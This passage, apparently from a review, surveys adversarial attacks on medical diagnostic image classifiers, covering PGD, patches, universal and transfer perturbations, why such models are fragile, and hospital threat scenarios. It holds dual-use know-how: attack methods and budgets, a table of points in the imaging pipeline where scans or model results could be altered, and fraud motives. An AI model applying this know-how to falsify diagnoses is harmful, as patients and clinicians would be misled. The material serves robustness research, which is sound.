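Here z_y is the score for the correct answer, z_other is the highest score among the wrong ones, and z₁ and z₃ are the largest and third-largest scores overall. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves the loss unchanged because the top and bottom of the fraction grow by the same factor. The version that aims at a chosen answer also uses the fourth-largest score, so it can't be applied as written to a model with only two possible answers. Many diagnostic models are of this kind, and their testers must replace or omit that part.

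*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, its automatic checks that each search has run long enough, and its variety of attacks. Fixed settings matter because researchers testing their own defence have little incentive to tune an attack until it succeeds. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) notes that AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of eight defended models to more than 30 percentage points below their published figures.

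The gain is much smaller for a typical model. Across the models that Croce and Hein tested under an L-infinity budget, the best standard version of PGD with cross-entropy left an average accuracy of 54.8%, and Auto-PGD left 54.0%. AutoAttack is mainly useful for the unusual model on which PGD fails badly, and Croce and Hein present it as a minimum test, not the strongest possible attack. The choice of attack may not matter for an undefended medical model, because PGD alone often lowers accuracy to 0%.

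### Three diagnostic models under attack

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) reported a well-known early experiment on medical images in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*. They built three classifiers from ResNet-50 networks that had already learned to classify everyday photographs in ImageNet, a large public collection. This pretraining is common in medical imaging because labelled scans are scarce. The first classifier detected diabetic retinopathy serious enough for a referral, the second detected pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung) on chest X-rays, and the third distinguished melanomas from benign moles.

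Their PGD attack took 20 steps with ε = 0.02, or about five brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. For the black-box version, they trained a second model with the same architecture, computed the perturbations on it, and gave the altered images to the first model.

Finlayson and colleagues also tested adversarial patches, which are small pictures that an attacker pastes onto the image. A patch's pixels can take any value, so it is visible, but the rest of the image is unchanged. They optimised each patch over the whole training set, with random positions and rotations, so that the same patch would work on any image. For comparison, they pasted on ordinary patches of the same scale, made from the real images that the model had assigned to the wrong diagnosis with the most confidence.

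The table gives accuracy followed by AUROC:

| Test images | Diabetic retinopathy | Pneumothorax | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% / 0.910 | 94.9% / 0.937 | 87.6% / 0.858 |
| PGD, white-box | 0.00% / 0.000 | 0.00% / 0.000 | 0.00% / 0.000 |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% / 0.002 | 15.1% / 0.014 | 37.9% / 0.071 |
| Ordinary patch | 78.5% / 0.828 | 92.1% / 0.539 | 67.5% / 0.482 |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% / 0.000 | 0.00% / 0.000 | 0.00% / 0.000 |
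| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% / 0.000 | 9.7% / 0.004 | 1.37% / 0.000 |

White-box PGD lowered accuracy to 0%, so the robustness gap equaled the clean accuracy, at 91.0, 94.9 and 87.6 points. Attacks normally give only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, but 0% is exact because accuracy can't go any lower.

An AUROC of zero means every diseased image received a lower score than every healthy one, which is far worse than guessing. The models' confidence did not reveal the attack either, since it averaged between 90% and 96% on unaltered images and 100% under white-box PGD.

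Ordinary patches lowered the melanoma model's accuracy by 20 points, perhaps because a patch can cover part of the mole. On chest X-rays, they reduced the AUROC to 0.539, close to guessing, though accuracy fell only from 94.9% to 92.1%. When most test images are healthy, accuracy can stay high even if the model can barely tell diseased images from healthy ones. Adversarial patches did far more harm than ordinary ones on all three tasks, so most of their effect came from the optimised pattern and not from covering part of the image.

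### One perturbation for many images

PGD requires a new calculation for each image, so the attacker must have the image first. An adversarial patch avoids both problems but is easy to see. A universal perturbation is a faint pattern that an attacker computes once and adds to any image.

Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, computed such patterns for seven architectures and three tasks: identifying seven kinds of skin lesion, four retinal conditions on cross-sectional OCT scans, and pneumonia on chest X-rays. Their algorithm starts with a blank pattern and works through the training images in random order. It uses FGSM to find a change to an image that pushes the classifier towards a wrong answer, adds that change to the pattern, and keeps the pattern within the budget.

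Hirano and colleagues set the budget at 4% of the average image norm for skin lesions and X-rays, and at 6% for OCT. Under the L-infinity norm this comes to about 10 and 15 brightness levels, two to three times as much as Finlayson and colleagues allowed. The table gives the fooling rate, the share of test images for which the pattern changed the model's answer, with the rate for a random pattern of the same size in brackets:

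| Architecture | Skin lesions | OCT | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 90.0% (11.8%) | 73.9% (3.4%) | 79.8% (3.0%) |
| VGG16 | 86.4% (3.5%) | 74.9% (1.8%) | 50.0% (2.2%) |
| VGG19 | 87.0% (3.7%) | 74.7% (2.1%) | 49.3% (4.4%) |
| ResNet50 | 87.9% (10.1%) | 74.8% (5.4%) | 73.0% (7.4%) |
| Inception ResNet V2 | 90.3% (15.2%) | 74.0% (3.2%) | 77.0% (3.3%) |
| DenseNet 121 | 82.9% (10.2%) | 73.0% (3.6%) | 71.7% (4.1%) |
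| DenseNet 169 | 84.2% (9.1%) | 72.3% (4.0%) | 71.3% (3.7%) |

A fooling rate includes every answer the attack changes, even those that were already wrong, so it differs from an error rate. For a task with two possible answers, the fooling rate and the clean accuracy together give the accuracy under attack to within a few points. Inception V3 classified 97.6% of clean X-rays correctly and changed its answer for 79.8% of them, so its accuracy under attack must have been between about 18% and 23%.

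Under attack, each of the two VGG networks gave nearly every X-ray the same answer. Half of the test X-rays showed pneumonia and half were normal, so both networks' accuracy was about 50%, no better than chance. Their fooling rates on X-rays were also about 50%, lower than those of the other networks, but this does not mean they were sturdier. On OCT scans, all seven architectures had fooling rates close to 75% for a similar reason. The four conditions were equally common, so a pattern that makes a network assign every scan to one condition changes about 75% of its answers.

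An attacker can also aim for a specific diagnosis. A pattern aimed at melanoma made Inception V3 label 94.4% of skin images as melanoma, compared with 12.2% for a random pattern. Another pattern made it label 96.1% of chest X-rays as normal, compared with 52.8% for a random pattern. Some architectures were less vulnerable. The melanoma pattern for VGG16 succeeded on only 40.4% of images.

These patterns transferred poorly to other architectures. Those computed on Inception V3 changed an average of about 45% of other architectures' answers for skin lesions, but only about 10% for X-rays and 2% for OCT. Patterns aimed at a particular diagnosis had almost no effect on other architectures. An attacker using a universal perturbation therefore didn't need to see each image in advance, but in this study usually still needed knowledge of the target model.

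### Attacks through a substitute model

Finlayson and colleagues' attacks transferred much better, but their substitute had the same architecture, pretraining and public source of training images as the target. Bortsova and colleagues varied all three. Their attacker could not query the target, which they considered the most realistic case for medical systems. They used FGSM and PGD with a maximum change of about 2.5 brightness levels, the largest that still looked subtle to them on every type of image.

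They tested two architectures, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and pathology slides. To separate the effect of the data, they divided each development set by patient into two equal halves. They trained the targets on the first half and the substitutes on the first half, on the second, or on half of the second. The table gives the target's AUROC, averaged over both architectures and both attacks:

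| Target model and substitute | Retina | Chest X-ray | Pathology |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pretrained target, no attack** | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Pretrained substitute, same architecture | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Pretrained substitute, different architecture | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| **Target without pretraining, no attack** | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, same data | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
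| Same architecture, other half of the data | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Different architecture, same data | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different architecture, other half of the data | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Different architecture, half of the other half | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

For retinal images, the attack was much more effective when the target and substitute had both been pretrained on ImageNet. It reduced the target's AUROC from 0.94 to 0.00, almost exactly as in Finlayson and colleagues' black-box experiment. When neither had been pretrained, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.44. When only the target had been pretrained, it kept an AUROC of 0.80 against a substitute of the same architecture, so the vulnerability seems to come from what the two models have in common.

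On pathology slides the effect was the opposite: attacks transferred less between pretrained models than between models trained from random weights. Pretraining also did not improve accuracy on these slides. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that networks that benefit from pretraining keep more of the features they learned from ImageNet, and that sharing these features helps attacks transfer.

Attacks were weaker when the substitute and target models were trained on different data, even when both halves came from the same collection. For pathology, training the substitute on the other half of the data raised the target's AUROC under attack from 0.41 to 0.67. A hospital with private training data may have more protection, since an outside attacker's images would probably come from other scanners and patients, but the experiment did not test that.

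Protection was greatest for small training sets. Bortsova and colleagues trained retinal models on a tenth of the first half of the data, about 3,900 images, and attacked them using substitute models trained on the second half. Without pretraining, the attack lowered the AUROC only from 0.61 to 0.60, but a model with an AUROC of 0.61 is of little use to a clinic. With pretraining, the AUROC was 0.88 on clean images and 0.13 under attack when the substitute had the same architecture.

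Bortsova and colleagues conclude that medical systems may not be very easy to attack without inside knowledge, because perturbations strong enough to transfer well to another model were often visible. Their conclusion applies to two basic attacks that, unlike more recent ones, were not designed to transfer.

In *LatAtk*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) perturbed only the diseased area of the image. One network marks the lesion and a second generates the perturbation. The researchers trained the second network to raise the substitute model's loss, to change which parts of the image influence that model's output, and to preserve fine texture so that the perturbation is harder to see. They reason that different models rely on similar features of a lesion, so disrupting those features should mislead models that the attacker has never seen.

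Li and colleagues tested four architectures, all pretrained on ImageNet, and averaged the success rates over the target models. LatAtk succeeded on 90.3% of retinal images when the models graded retinopathy into five levels, and on 89.0% when they sorted the images into two classes. It succeeded on only 37.4% of skin lesion images, which the models classified as benign or malignant. Li and colleagues think the boundary between two broad groups, each containing several diseases, is harder for a perturbation to cross.

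The new method, LatAtk, added less than the 90% figure suggests. On the five-level retinal task, the best older attack was only about 4.5 points behind on average, and ordinary PGD did slightly better than LatAtk when DenseNet was the substitute. Much of the success probably came from the models' shared pretraining, which would be consistent with Bortsova and colleagues' retinal results. Li and colleagues state the maximum perturbation as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another. On a 0-to-1 scale, 0.01 is under three brightness levels and 0.1 is more than 25, so their success rates are hard to compare with those of other studies.

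Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, tested transfer attacks on seven architectures and four medical datasets. Six attacks that each used one substitute model succeeded about 81% of the time against other models, and a combined attack that used several models succeeded 92% of the time. These rates are weak evidence about diagnostic systems. The networks had been trained only on everyday photographs, so they would have misclassified many of the medical images without any attack, and the success rate counts those errors as successes. The combined attack also appears to have used the target model's gradients, which a black-box attacker would not have.

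### Newer models without defences

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks that are now several years old. Vision transformers have since become common. One of them had an advantage on the corrupted images of MedMNIST-C, but that advantage does not carry over to attacks. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) reports that early claims that transformers were more robust often compared large, heavily pretrained transformers with smaller convolutional networks. When size and training were matched, both types were vulnerable.

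*Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) tested a compact transformer and several other models on small medical datasets. Every model's performance dropped sharply under both FGSM and PGD. The transformer had the best average rank under FGSM, but an older type of model beat it under PGD, and the best model varied by dataset. The design choices that helped with clean and corrupted images did not make the models robust to white-box attack.

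*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) tested models that rely on nonrobust features, which are patterns that help predict the diagnosis but that a small perturbation can disrupt. AutoAttack, with a budget of four brightness levels, reduced these models' balanced accuracy to 0% on all the datasets tested. Adversarially trained models kept much of their balanced accuracy.

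Large pathology models are also vulnerable, even to attackers who don't have their weights. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked seven foundation models trained on large collections of tissue images. Developers use these models to turn an image into a list of features, then train a small classifier on those features. Wang and colleagues used one model, UNI2-h, to compute a single pattern for altering images, designed to change their features as much as possible.

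With the pattern added, a classifier built on UNI2-h to identify nine types of tissue classified only 12.3% of images correctly, not much better than guessing. The same pattern lowered accuracy from 97.2% to 25.5% for a classifier built on another model, Virchow2, and from 96.4% to 48.7% for one built on Prov-GigaPath. Random noise of the same size had a negligible effect. A pattern tailored to individual images lowered accuracy on those images from 97.4% to 0%, but left it at 95.0% on other images.

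This is much stronger transfer than Hirano and colleagues found for universal perturbations. All seven foundation models are vision transformers, whereas Hirano and colleagues tested transfer between different convolutional designs. Wang and colleagues also attacked the features instead of the final answer, and they randomly hid parts of the input during the search to keep the pattern from depending on one model's quirks. Their budget was large, at 20 brightness levels, although they describe the altered images as almost indistinguishable from the originals. The pattern still lowered accuracy by about 20% on tissue images from a different collection, covering six tumour types not used in the search. Computing it took 900 images and about 13 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

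## Why are diagnostic models so easy to fool?

Diagnostic models are easy to fool partly because, like other image classifiers, they rely on non-robust features, which are faint patterns that help predict the label but that tiny changes can reverse. Researchers often add that medical images are easier to attack than everyday photographs. This seems true of X-rays and scans, but the evidence usually cited for it compares unlike things, and the cause is still unclear.

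### Comparing medical images with photographs

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, made the best-known case for a difference. They took ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them for the same three tasks as Finlayson and colleagues: diabetic retinopathy, pneumothorax and skin cancer. They then ran four white-box attacks with budgets from 0.2/255 to 5/255. A budget of 1/255 was enough to bring accuracy close to zero:

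| Attack at ε = 1/255 | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 94.0% | 87.6% |
| FGSM | 1.2% | 1.9% | 30.0% |
| PGD | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

These networks take pixel values from −1 to 1. If the budget applied to that scale, the change was only half a brightness level.

Ma and colleagues contrast this with photographs, for which they say attacks often need more than 8/255. However, they took that figure from earlier research. The figure also refers to targeted attacks, which are harder than untargeted ones with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. On a two-class medical model, the two kinds of attack are the same.

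Untargeted attacks on photographs need much smaller pixel changes. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021), ordinary convolutional networks kept at most 30% accuracy when PGD could change each pixel by about a quarter of a level. Ma and colleagues' chest X-ray model kept 0.6% accuracy at a budget of 0.3 of a level (0.3/255). The X-ray model may well be more fragile, but both kinds of model fail at budgets below one level. The X-ray model was also weak before the attack, with a clean AUROC of only 0.61 despite 94% clean accuracy.

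The number of classes probably doesn't explain the difference. When Ma and colleagues added a third and then a fourth class to the chest X-ray task, accuracy under FGSM at 0.3/255 fell from 16% to 10% and then 3%. Clean accuracy also fell, from 94% to 84%, so the extra classes made the task harder too. If more classes make a model easier to attack, photograph classifiers should be more vulnerable than medical ones, because they usually have more classes.

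In a 2021 experiment on cancer images, researchers ran the same attacks on medical and everyday images. They trained VGG16 networks to recognise cancer in lung nodules on CT, breast lesions on mammograms and brain lesions on MRI. They trained others on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10). The table gives accuracy under PGD with ε = 0.004, or about one brightness level if pixel values run from 0 to 1:

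| Images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| CT | 75.4% | 25.6% |
| Mammography | 76.4% | 23.9% |
| MRI | 93.6% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.1% | 71.9% |
| MNIST | 99.1% | 99.0% |

Each medical model's accuracy under attack is close to 100% minus its clean accuracy, as it would be if the attack reversed every answer, including the wrong ones. If it did, the models were right under attack only on images they got wrong without it, and their worst-case accuracy was roughly zero.

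The comparison with everyday images is still uneven. The medical tasks had two classes, while the everyday tasks had ten. MNIST and CIFAR-10 images are only 28 and 32 pixels wide, so an attacker has fewer pixels across which tiny changes can add up. The medical datasets contained between 1,696 and 4,000 lesions, compared with 60,000 or more everyday images. The CT and mammography models were also wrong about a quarter of the time before any attack, so many images probably lay close to the boundary between the two classes. Removing the 20% of medical images that were easiest to attack raised accuracy on the rest by 4 to 6 percentage points, which suggests that models also tend to misclassify the images that are easiest to attack.

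In *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, Konz and Mazurowski (2024) removed most of these differences. They compared seven radiology datasets with four everyday ones, including ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Every task had two equally common classes, every image was 224 by 224 pixels, and the same six convolutional networks were trained on the same numbers of images, from 500 to 1,750. Under FGSM, the loss usually rose more for the radiology models. This is better evidence of a real difference in vulnerability, although FGSM is a weak attack and the CIFAR-10 images were enlarged from 32 by 32 pixels, which added no detail.

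Konz and Mazurowski also tested photographs of skin lesions. With some networks, these were about as hard to attack as everyday photographs. With others, they were easier to attack than everyday photographs but harder than radiology images. "Medical images" may therefore be too broad a category for the claim.

### Texture, large networks and similar images

Ma and colleagues think texture helps explain why diagnostic models are easy to fool. They drew saliency maps, which mark the pixels where a change would most affect the loss, and found larger marked areas on some medical images than on photographs. They suggest that rich biological textures make the model sensitive to areas outside the lesion, where small changes can alter the diagnosis. They call this only a partial explanation because photographs can have complex textures too.

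Ma and colleagues put more weight on network size than on texture. ResNet-50 was designed to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, and they argue that it is too large for a simple medical task. As evidence, they altered example images by up to 8/255 in two directions and plotted the loss, which rose steeply around the medical images and stayed fairly flat around the photographs. But a steep rise in loss after a small change is almost the definition of "easy to fool", so the plots mostly show the same finding again. Ma and colleagues did not vary texture or network size, so their evidence for both explanations is correlational.

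Ma and colleagues also found that the attacks were easy to detect. Simple detectors trained on the values in the network's second-last layer told altered images from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 for every attack and dataset. On photographs, comparable detectors often score below 0.80 against some attacks. A detector trained on FGSM or PGD alone also recognised the other attacks. Attention maps suggest that attacks on medical images are easier to detect because they move the network's attention away from the lesion altogether. In a photograph of a cat, the attack moved it only from the ear to the face. The attacks were not designed to evade a detector, and Ma and colleagues expect that attacks aimed at the diseased area could be harder to spot.

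Konz and Mazurowski propose a different cause, which they call label sharpness. For a two-class task it comes to

label sharpness = 1 / (distance between the two most similar images with different labels)

A small tumour changes the correct label of a breast MRI but leaves most of the image unchanged, whereas photographs of two different objects usually differ throughout. Konz and Mazurowski measured this difference using label sharpness, which is higher when similar images have different labels. From 1,000 images at a time, they estimated that it was about 2.5 times as high in radiology datasets as in datasets of everyday photographs.

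Across all 11 datasets, sharper labels were associated with greater damage from FGSM, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.77 depending on the network and the attack budget. But among the four datasets of everyday photographs, the correlation was always negative (−0.24 to −0.66), and among the radiology datasets it ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. The overall trend could therefore come from some other difference between radiology images and photographs. Konz and Mazurowski also prove that sharper labels lower a guaranteed minimum level of robustness, assuming that the network responds as smoothly to altered images as to real ones. Adversarial examples are a reason to doubt that assumption.

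A better test would keep the images and change the labels. Konz and Mazurowski did this with brain CT scans, training networks to detect either any haemorrhage or only one type, but they compared clean performance and did not attack those networks.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, published in May 2026, repeats the claim that medical images are more vulnerable and cites their standardised look as a reason. Testing this explanation also requires an experiment that changes one property and holds the others fixed.

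### Patterns that predict the diagnosis but are easy to reverse

A non-robust feature can be useful and fragile at once. For example, suppose a disease makes each of 10,000 pixels brighter by 0.001 on average (on a 0-to-1 scale), while each pixel also varies at random with a standard deviation of 0.05. No doctor could see the difference, and no single pixel is informative. Adding up all the pixels gives

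average difference between diseased and healthy = 10,000 × 0.001 = 10

standard deviation of the total = √10,000 × 0.05 = 5

If the two groups are equally common, a classifier with its threshold halfway between them would be right about 84% of the time. But an attacker who darkens a quarter of the pixels by one brightness level lowers the total by 2,500/255, or about 9.8. A typical diseased image then scores the same as a typical healthy one.

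*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, the April 2026 study of five MedMNIST datasets, tested whether medical networks learn such patterns. The researchers trained a network normally, took the training images it classified correctly, and picked a random diagnosis for each. They used PGD to alter each image by at most four brightness levels so that the network gave the chosen diagnosis, then relabelled the image with that diagnosis. To a specialist, the new training set would look like ordinary images with random labels, because only the non-robust features that PGD had inserted matched the labels.

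The researchers trained a second network on this set and then tested it on unaltered images with correct labels. It performed above chance on all five datasets, with a balanced accuracy of 59.2% on nine types of colorectal tissue (chance is 11%) and 81.6% on pneumonia X-rays (chance is 50%). Because the researchers had removed the link between the visible content and the label but left the non-robust features in place, the result shows that these features exist in medical images and are useful for diagnosis. It doesn't show that medical images contain more of them than photographs do, since the experiment included no photographs.

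The researchers also used adversarial training to produce networks that rely mainly on robust features. The table compares their balanced accuracy with that of ordinary networks on clean images, on the corrupted images of MedMNIST-C, and under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255:

| Dataset and network | Clean | Corrupted | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, all features | 88.6% | 24.9% | 0% |
| Tissue, mainly robust features | 76.1% | 45.8% | 57.5% |
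| Retinal OCT, all features | 82.9% | 27.7% | 0% |
| Retinal OCT, mainly robust features | 72.6% | 60.9% | 59.0% |

Non-robust features thus helped on images like those in the training set but seemed to reduce accuracy when the images changed. Networks trained on these features alone did only slightly better than chance on corrupted images, except on the pneumonia dataset, where they still did well. That was also the only dataset on which the mainly robust network was not the best on corrupted images. The evidence about corruption is less direct than that from the relabelling experiment, because adversarial training may change more than the choice of features. All the images were 32 by 32 pixels, and all the networks had the same convolutional design.

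### Does a smaller network resist attack better?

Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, did what Ma and colleagues had not and varied the network. They trained five networks, without pretraining, on chest X-rays, skin lesions and OCT scans, and repeated the training ten times with different splits of the data. All five had clean accuracies of 95% to 97%. Under PGD they differed widely:

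| Network | Chest X-ray, ε = 1 | Skin, ε = 0.1 | OCT, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBR-LargeT (5 convolutional layers) | 88.4% | 92.6% | 78.4% |
| ResNet-8 | 15.1% | 53.3% | 55.9% |
| ResNet-20 | 7.1% | 38.2% | 35.2% |
| ResNet-32 | 0.4% | 41.8% | 38.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8% | 43.6% | 36.1% |

The budgets appear to be in brightness levels, and the table shows, for each dataset, the budget at which the networks differed most. The skin budget would then be a tenth of a level, which is too small a change for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store.

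Rodriguez and colleagues advise developers who can't defend their models to choose the smallest one that performs well enough. But CBR-LargeT is the simplest of the five only in its number of layers. It uses 7 by 7 filters and doubles their number at each layer, from 32 to 512, giving it about 8.5 million weights. The usual versions of ResNet-20 and ResNet-32 have fewer than half a million. CBR-LargeT also lacks a ResNet's skip connections, which carry values past some layers. The experiment shows that the choice of network can greatly affect robustness, but it can't show that size is the reason.

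The four ResNets make a fairer comparison because they share a design. ResNet-8 did best on all three datasets, but the other three show no consistent order. On photographs, by contrast, *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) found that larger models and models pretrained on more data tended to be more robust. If large networks are a problem in medicine, the cause may be the small training sets.

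### Transformers and convolutional networks

In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet and a vision transformer to tell three subtypes of kidney cancer apart on slides from 897 patients, then tested them on 249 patients from another source. The two did about equally well on clean images, with AUROCs of 0.960 and 0.958. Under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.0015, or about 0.4 brightness levels, the ResNet's AUROC fell to 0.429 and the transformer's only to 0.827.

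The transformer had more weights and had seen more images in pretraining, so Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues added BiT, a larger convolutional network with more pretraining than the ResNet. The table shows how often PGD succeeded against each network on 450 image tiles:

| Budget in brightness levels | ResNet | BiT | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 14.4% | 16.2% | 2.2% |
| 0.2 | 34.7% | 33.8% | 7.3% |
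| 0.4 | 50.2% | 45.6% | 14.4% |
| 25.5 | 64.0% | 63.3% | 60.9% |

BiT did about as badly as the ResNet, which is evidence that size and pretraining don't explain the transformer's advantage. But BiT is only one control, and *In Transformer We Trust?* reports that transformers and convolutional networks are both vulnerable when researchers match their size and training. The transformer's advantage also nearly vanished at the largest budget. The experiment tested no budgets between 0.4 and 25.5 levels, a range that includes the one to eight levels most other studies use.

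Experiments on photographs provide some evidence that a model's design does affect its robustness. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, a transformer kept 39.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at about a quarter of a level, while a version with added ResNet blocks kept 27.7%. But transformers are far from safe, as Wang and colleagues' attack on pathology models showed. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* suggests that attackers can exploit the attention mechanism that links the patches of an image.

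### A ranking that does not follow from its data

Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, ranked five convolutional designs by robustness on 3,297 photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions. They describe the test as AutoAttack, but their settings list only two of its four parts, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and Square Attack. Without a defence, this test left ConvNeXt, a recent design that borrows ideas from transformers, with 12.7% accuracy and the others with 0.3% or less. They then used adversarial training at ε = 2/255, once per network, and tested at 4/255:

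| Network after adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Clean AUROC | FGSM | PGD | Partial AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 60.2% | 0.45 | 82.7% | 66.2% | 27.9% |
| DenseNet121 | 70.2% | 0.67 | 85.6% | 64.7% | 47.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | 70.2% | 0.89 | 66.4% | 19.9% | 0.2% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 46.5% | 0.39 | 80.8% | 46.1% | 7.4% |
| ConvNeXt | 82.3% | 0.92 | 81.2% | 78.6% | 73.8% |

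Neethunath and colleagues conclude that ConvNeXt's design makes it easier to defend and that designs built for speed, such as MobileNetV2, are fragile. But training seems to have gone wrong for most of the networks. ResNet50 and EfficientNet-B2 rank clean images worse than guessing. A model that called every lesion benign would be right about 55% of the time, more often than EfficientNet-B2. ResNet50, DenseNet121 and EfficientNet-B2 are also 15 to 34 percentage points more accurate under FGSM than on clean images. An attack that works should lower accuracy, so these networks may have learned to infer the correct label from the perturbation, which FGSM computes using that label.

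Another possible cause is batch normalisation, which rescales values inside a network using averages collected during training. Those averages can be wrong for clean images if the network was trained on attacked ones. Unlike ConvNeXt, the other four designs normally use batch normalisation, so the ranking may show which network happened to suit this training method.

Neethunath and colleagues suggest that MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B2 are fragile because they filter each channel of the image separately, but ConvNeXt does that too. Filter size might be a better explanation, since ConvNeXt and CBR-LargeT both use 7 by 7 filters throughout much of the network, while most of the other models use smaller ones. Researchers could test this by changing the filter size within a single design and training each version several times.

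## Could an attack happen in a hospital, and would a clinician notice?

An intruder in a hospital's network could probably alter scans before anyone read them, and in experiments radiologists often failed to notice altered images. An intruder's motive is less clear, since there are easier ways to harm a hospital. Organizations that submit images legitimately, such as a clinic that wants an insurer to pay for an operation, may have a better reason to fool a model.

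### From the scanner to the radiologist

A CT scan passes through several computers before anyone makes a diagnosis. A technician controls the scanner from a workstation, which sends the images to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), the hospital's central image archive. The images travel in a standard format called DICOM, which stores the pixels with details of the patient and the scan. Radiologists open the images on a viewing workstation, usually in the department but sometimes at home. If the hospital uses a diagnostic model, software sends the model a copy of the images, and the result goes to the archive or the reporting system.

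Somebody with the right access could interfere at any of these points, and the location determines who sees the altered image:

| Point of interference | People who normally have access | Model receives | Radiologist sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner workstation | Technicians, service engineers | Altered image | Altered image |
| Network or archive | IT staff, software suppliers | Altered image | Altered image |
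| Copy sent to the model | IT staff, the model's supplier | Altered image | Original image |
| Viewing workstation | Radiologists, IT staff | Original image | Altered image |
| Model's result | IT staff, the model's supplier | Original image | Original image with a false result |

An outsider could gain the same access by stealing a password or infecting a computer. Changing the model's result would be the simplest way to falsify its diagnosis, because that requires no knowledge of the model and no change to any pixel.

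For *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues tested the security of one hospital's radiology department, with permission. They connected a small device to the network beside a CT scanner and intercepted a scan of a medical dummy, which the hospital's system had sent without effective encryption. The supplier of the hospital's image archive (PACS), which had more than 2,000 installations, told them that hospitals did not usually encrypt this traffic. The researchers also found 842 PACS servers that anyone could reach from the internet. *Medico-legal considerations in post-mortem imaging data* (2026) still lists unencrypted transfers, outdated operating systems and weak access control as common problems.

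Some images reach a model without passing through a hospital network. For example, a dermatologist in a private clinic might photograph a mole and upload the picture to an insurer. Someone could alter that picture without breaking into a computer system.

### Who would want to fool a model?

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues argue in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Science, 2019) that health care already rewards people for influencing automated decisions. Their main example is medical billing in the United States, where insurers use software to detect fraud. Some providers submit codes for more expensive services than they performed. Others stay within the rules but choose their codes carefully. For instance, the Endocrine Society advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse that combination. It suggested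 billing for the component diseases, such as high blood pressure, instead.

The same contest could extend to images. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an insurer that pays for mole removal only if a classifier labels the mole malignant. A dishonest clinic might first send pictures of other patients' moles. If the insurer began checking whose mole was pictured, the clinic could send a picture of the patient's own mole with an imperceptible perturbation, computed with the gradient methods described earlier.

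Drug and device companies could have a similar incentive in clinical trials. Regulators have shown interest in letting algorithms measure whether a treatment worked. A company could perturb the images taken after treatment so that the algorithm reported an improvement. Some trial staff might do this for money, and others because they believed a product with borderline results would save lives.

A doctor might also manipulate an algorithm's input to help a patient. In Finlayson and colleagues' text-based example, an insurer uses a risk model to refuse an opioid prescription, and a doctor who is certain that the patient needs the drug adds phrases or billing codes that secure approval. Doing the same with images might be very simple, because rotating a picture can change a classifier's output and a dermatologist can hold the camera at any angle. It would therefore be hard to tell manipulation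 from careful photography.

Mirsky and colleagues describe other motives that involve harming a particular person or institution. An attacker might add a tumour to a political candidate's scan to make the candidate withdraw, sabotage a rival's research, or demand money to reveal which scans were false. Patients might add an injury to their own scans to claim on their insurance.

All of these cases are hypothetical. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care. A later article in Radiology Business reports that the radiologist Brendan Kelly and co-authors acknowledged that no attack using malware to alter DICOM files had occurred. Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), says in Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) that there are no published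 data on successful attacks of any kind against radiology departments specifically. Chen also says that such attacks have increased exponentially since 2000, but this would be hard to establish without such data.

The lack of recorded cases is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a successful perturbation would look like an ordinary mistake by the model. Digital signatures would expose the perturbation, but Mirsky and colleagues had never seen a PACS use them.

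### Adding and removing lung tumours

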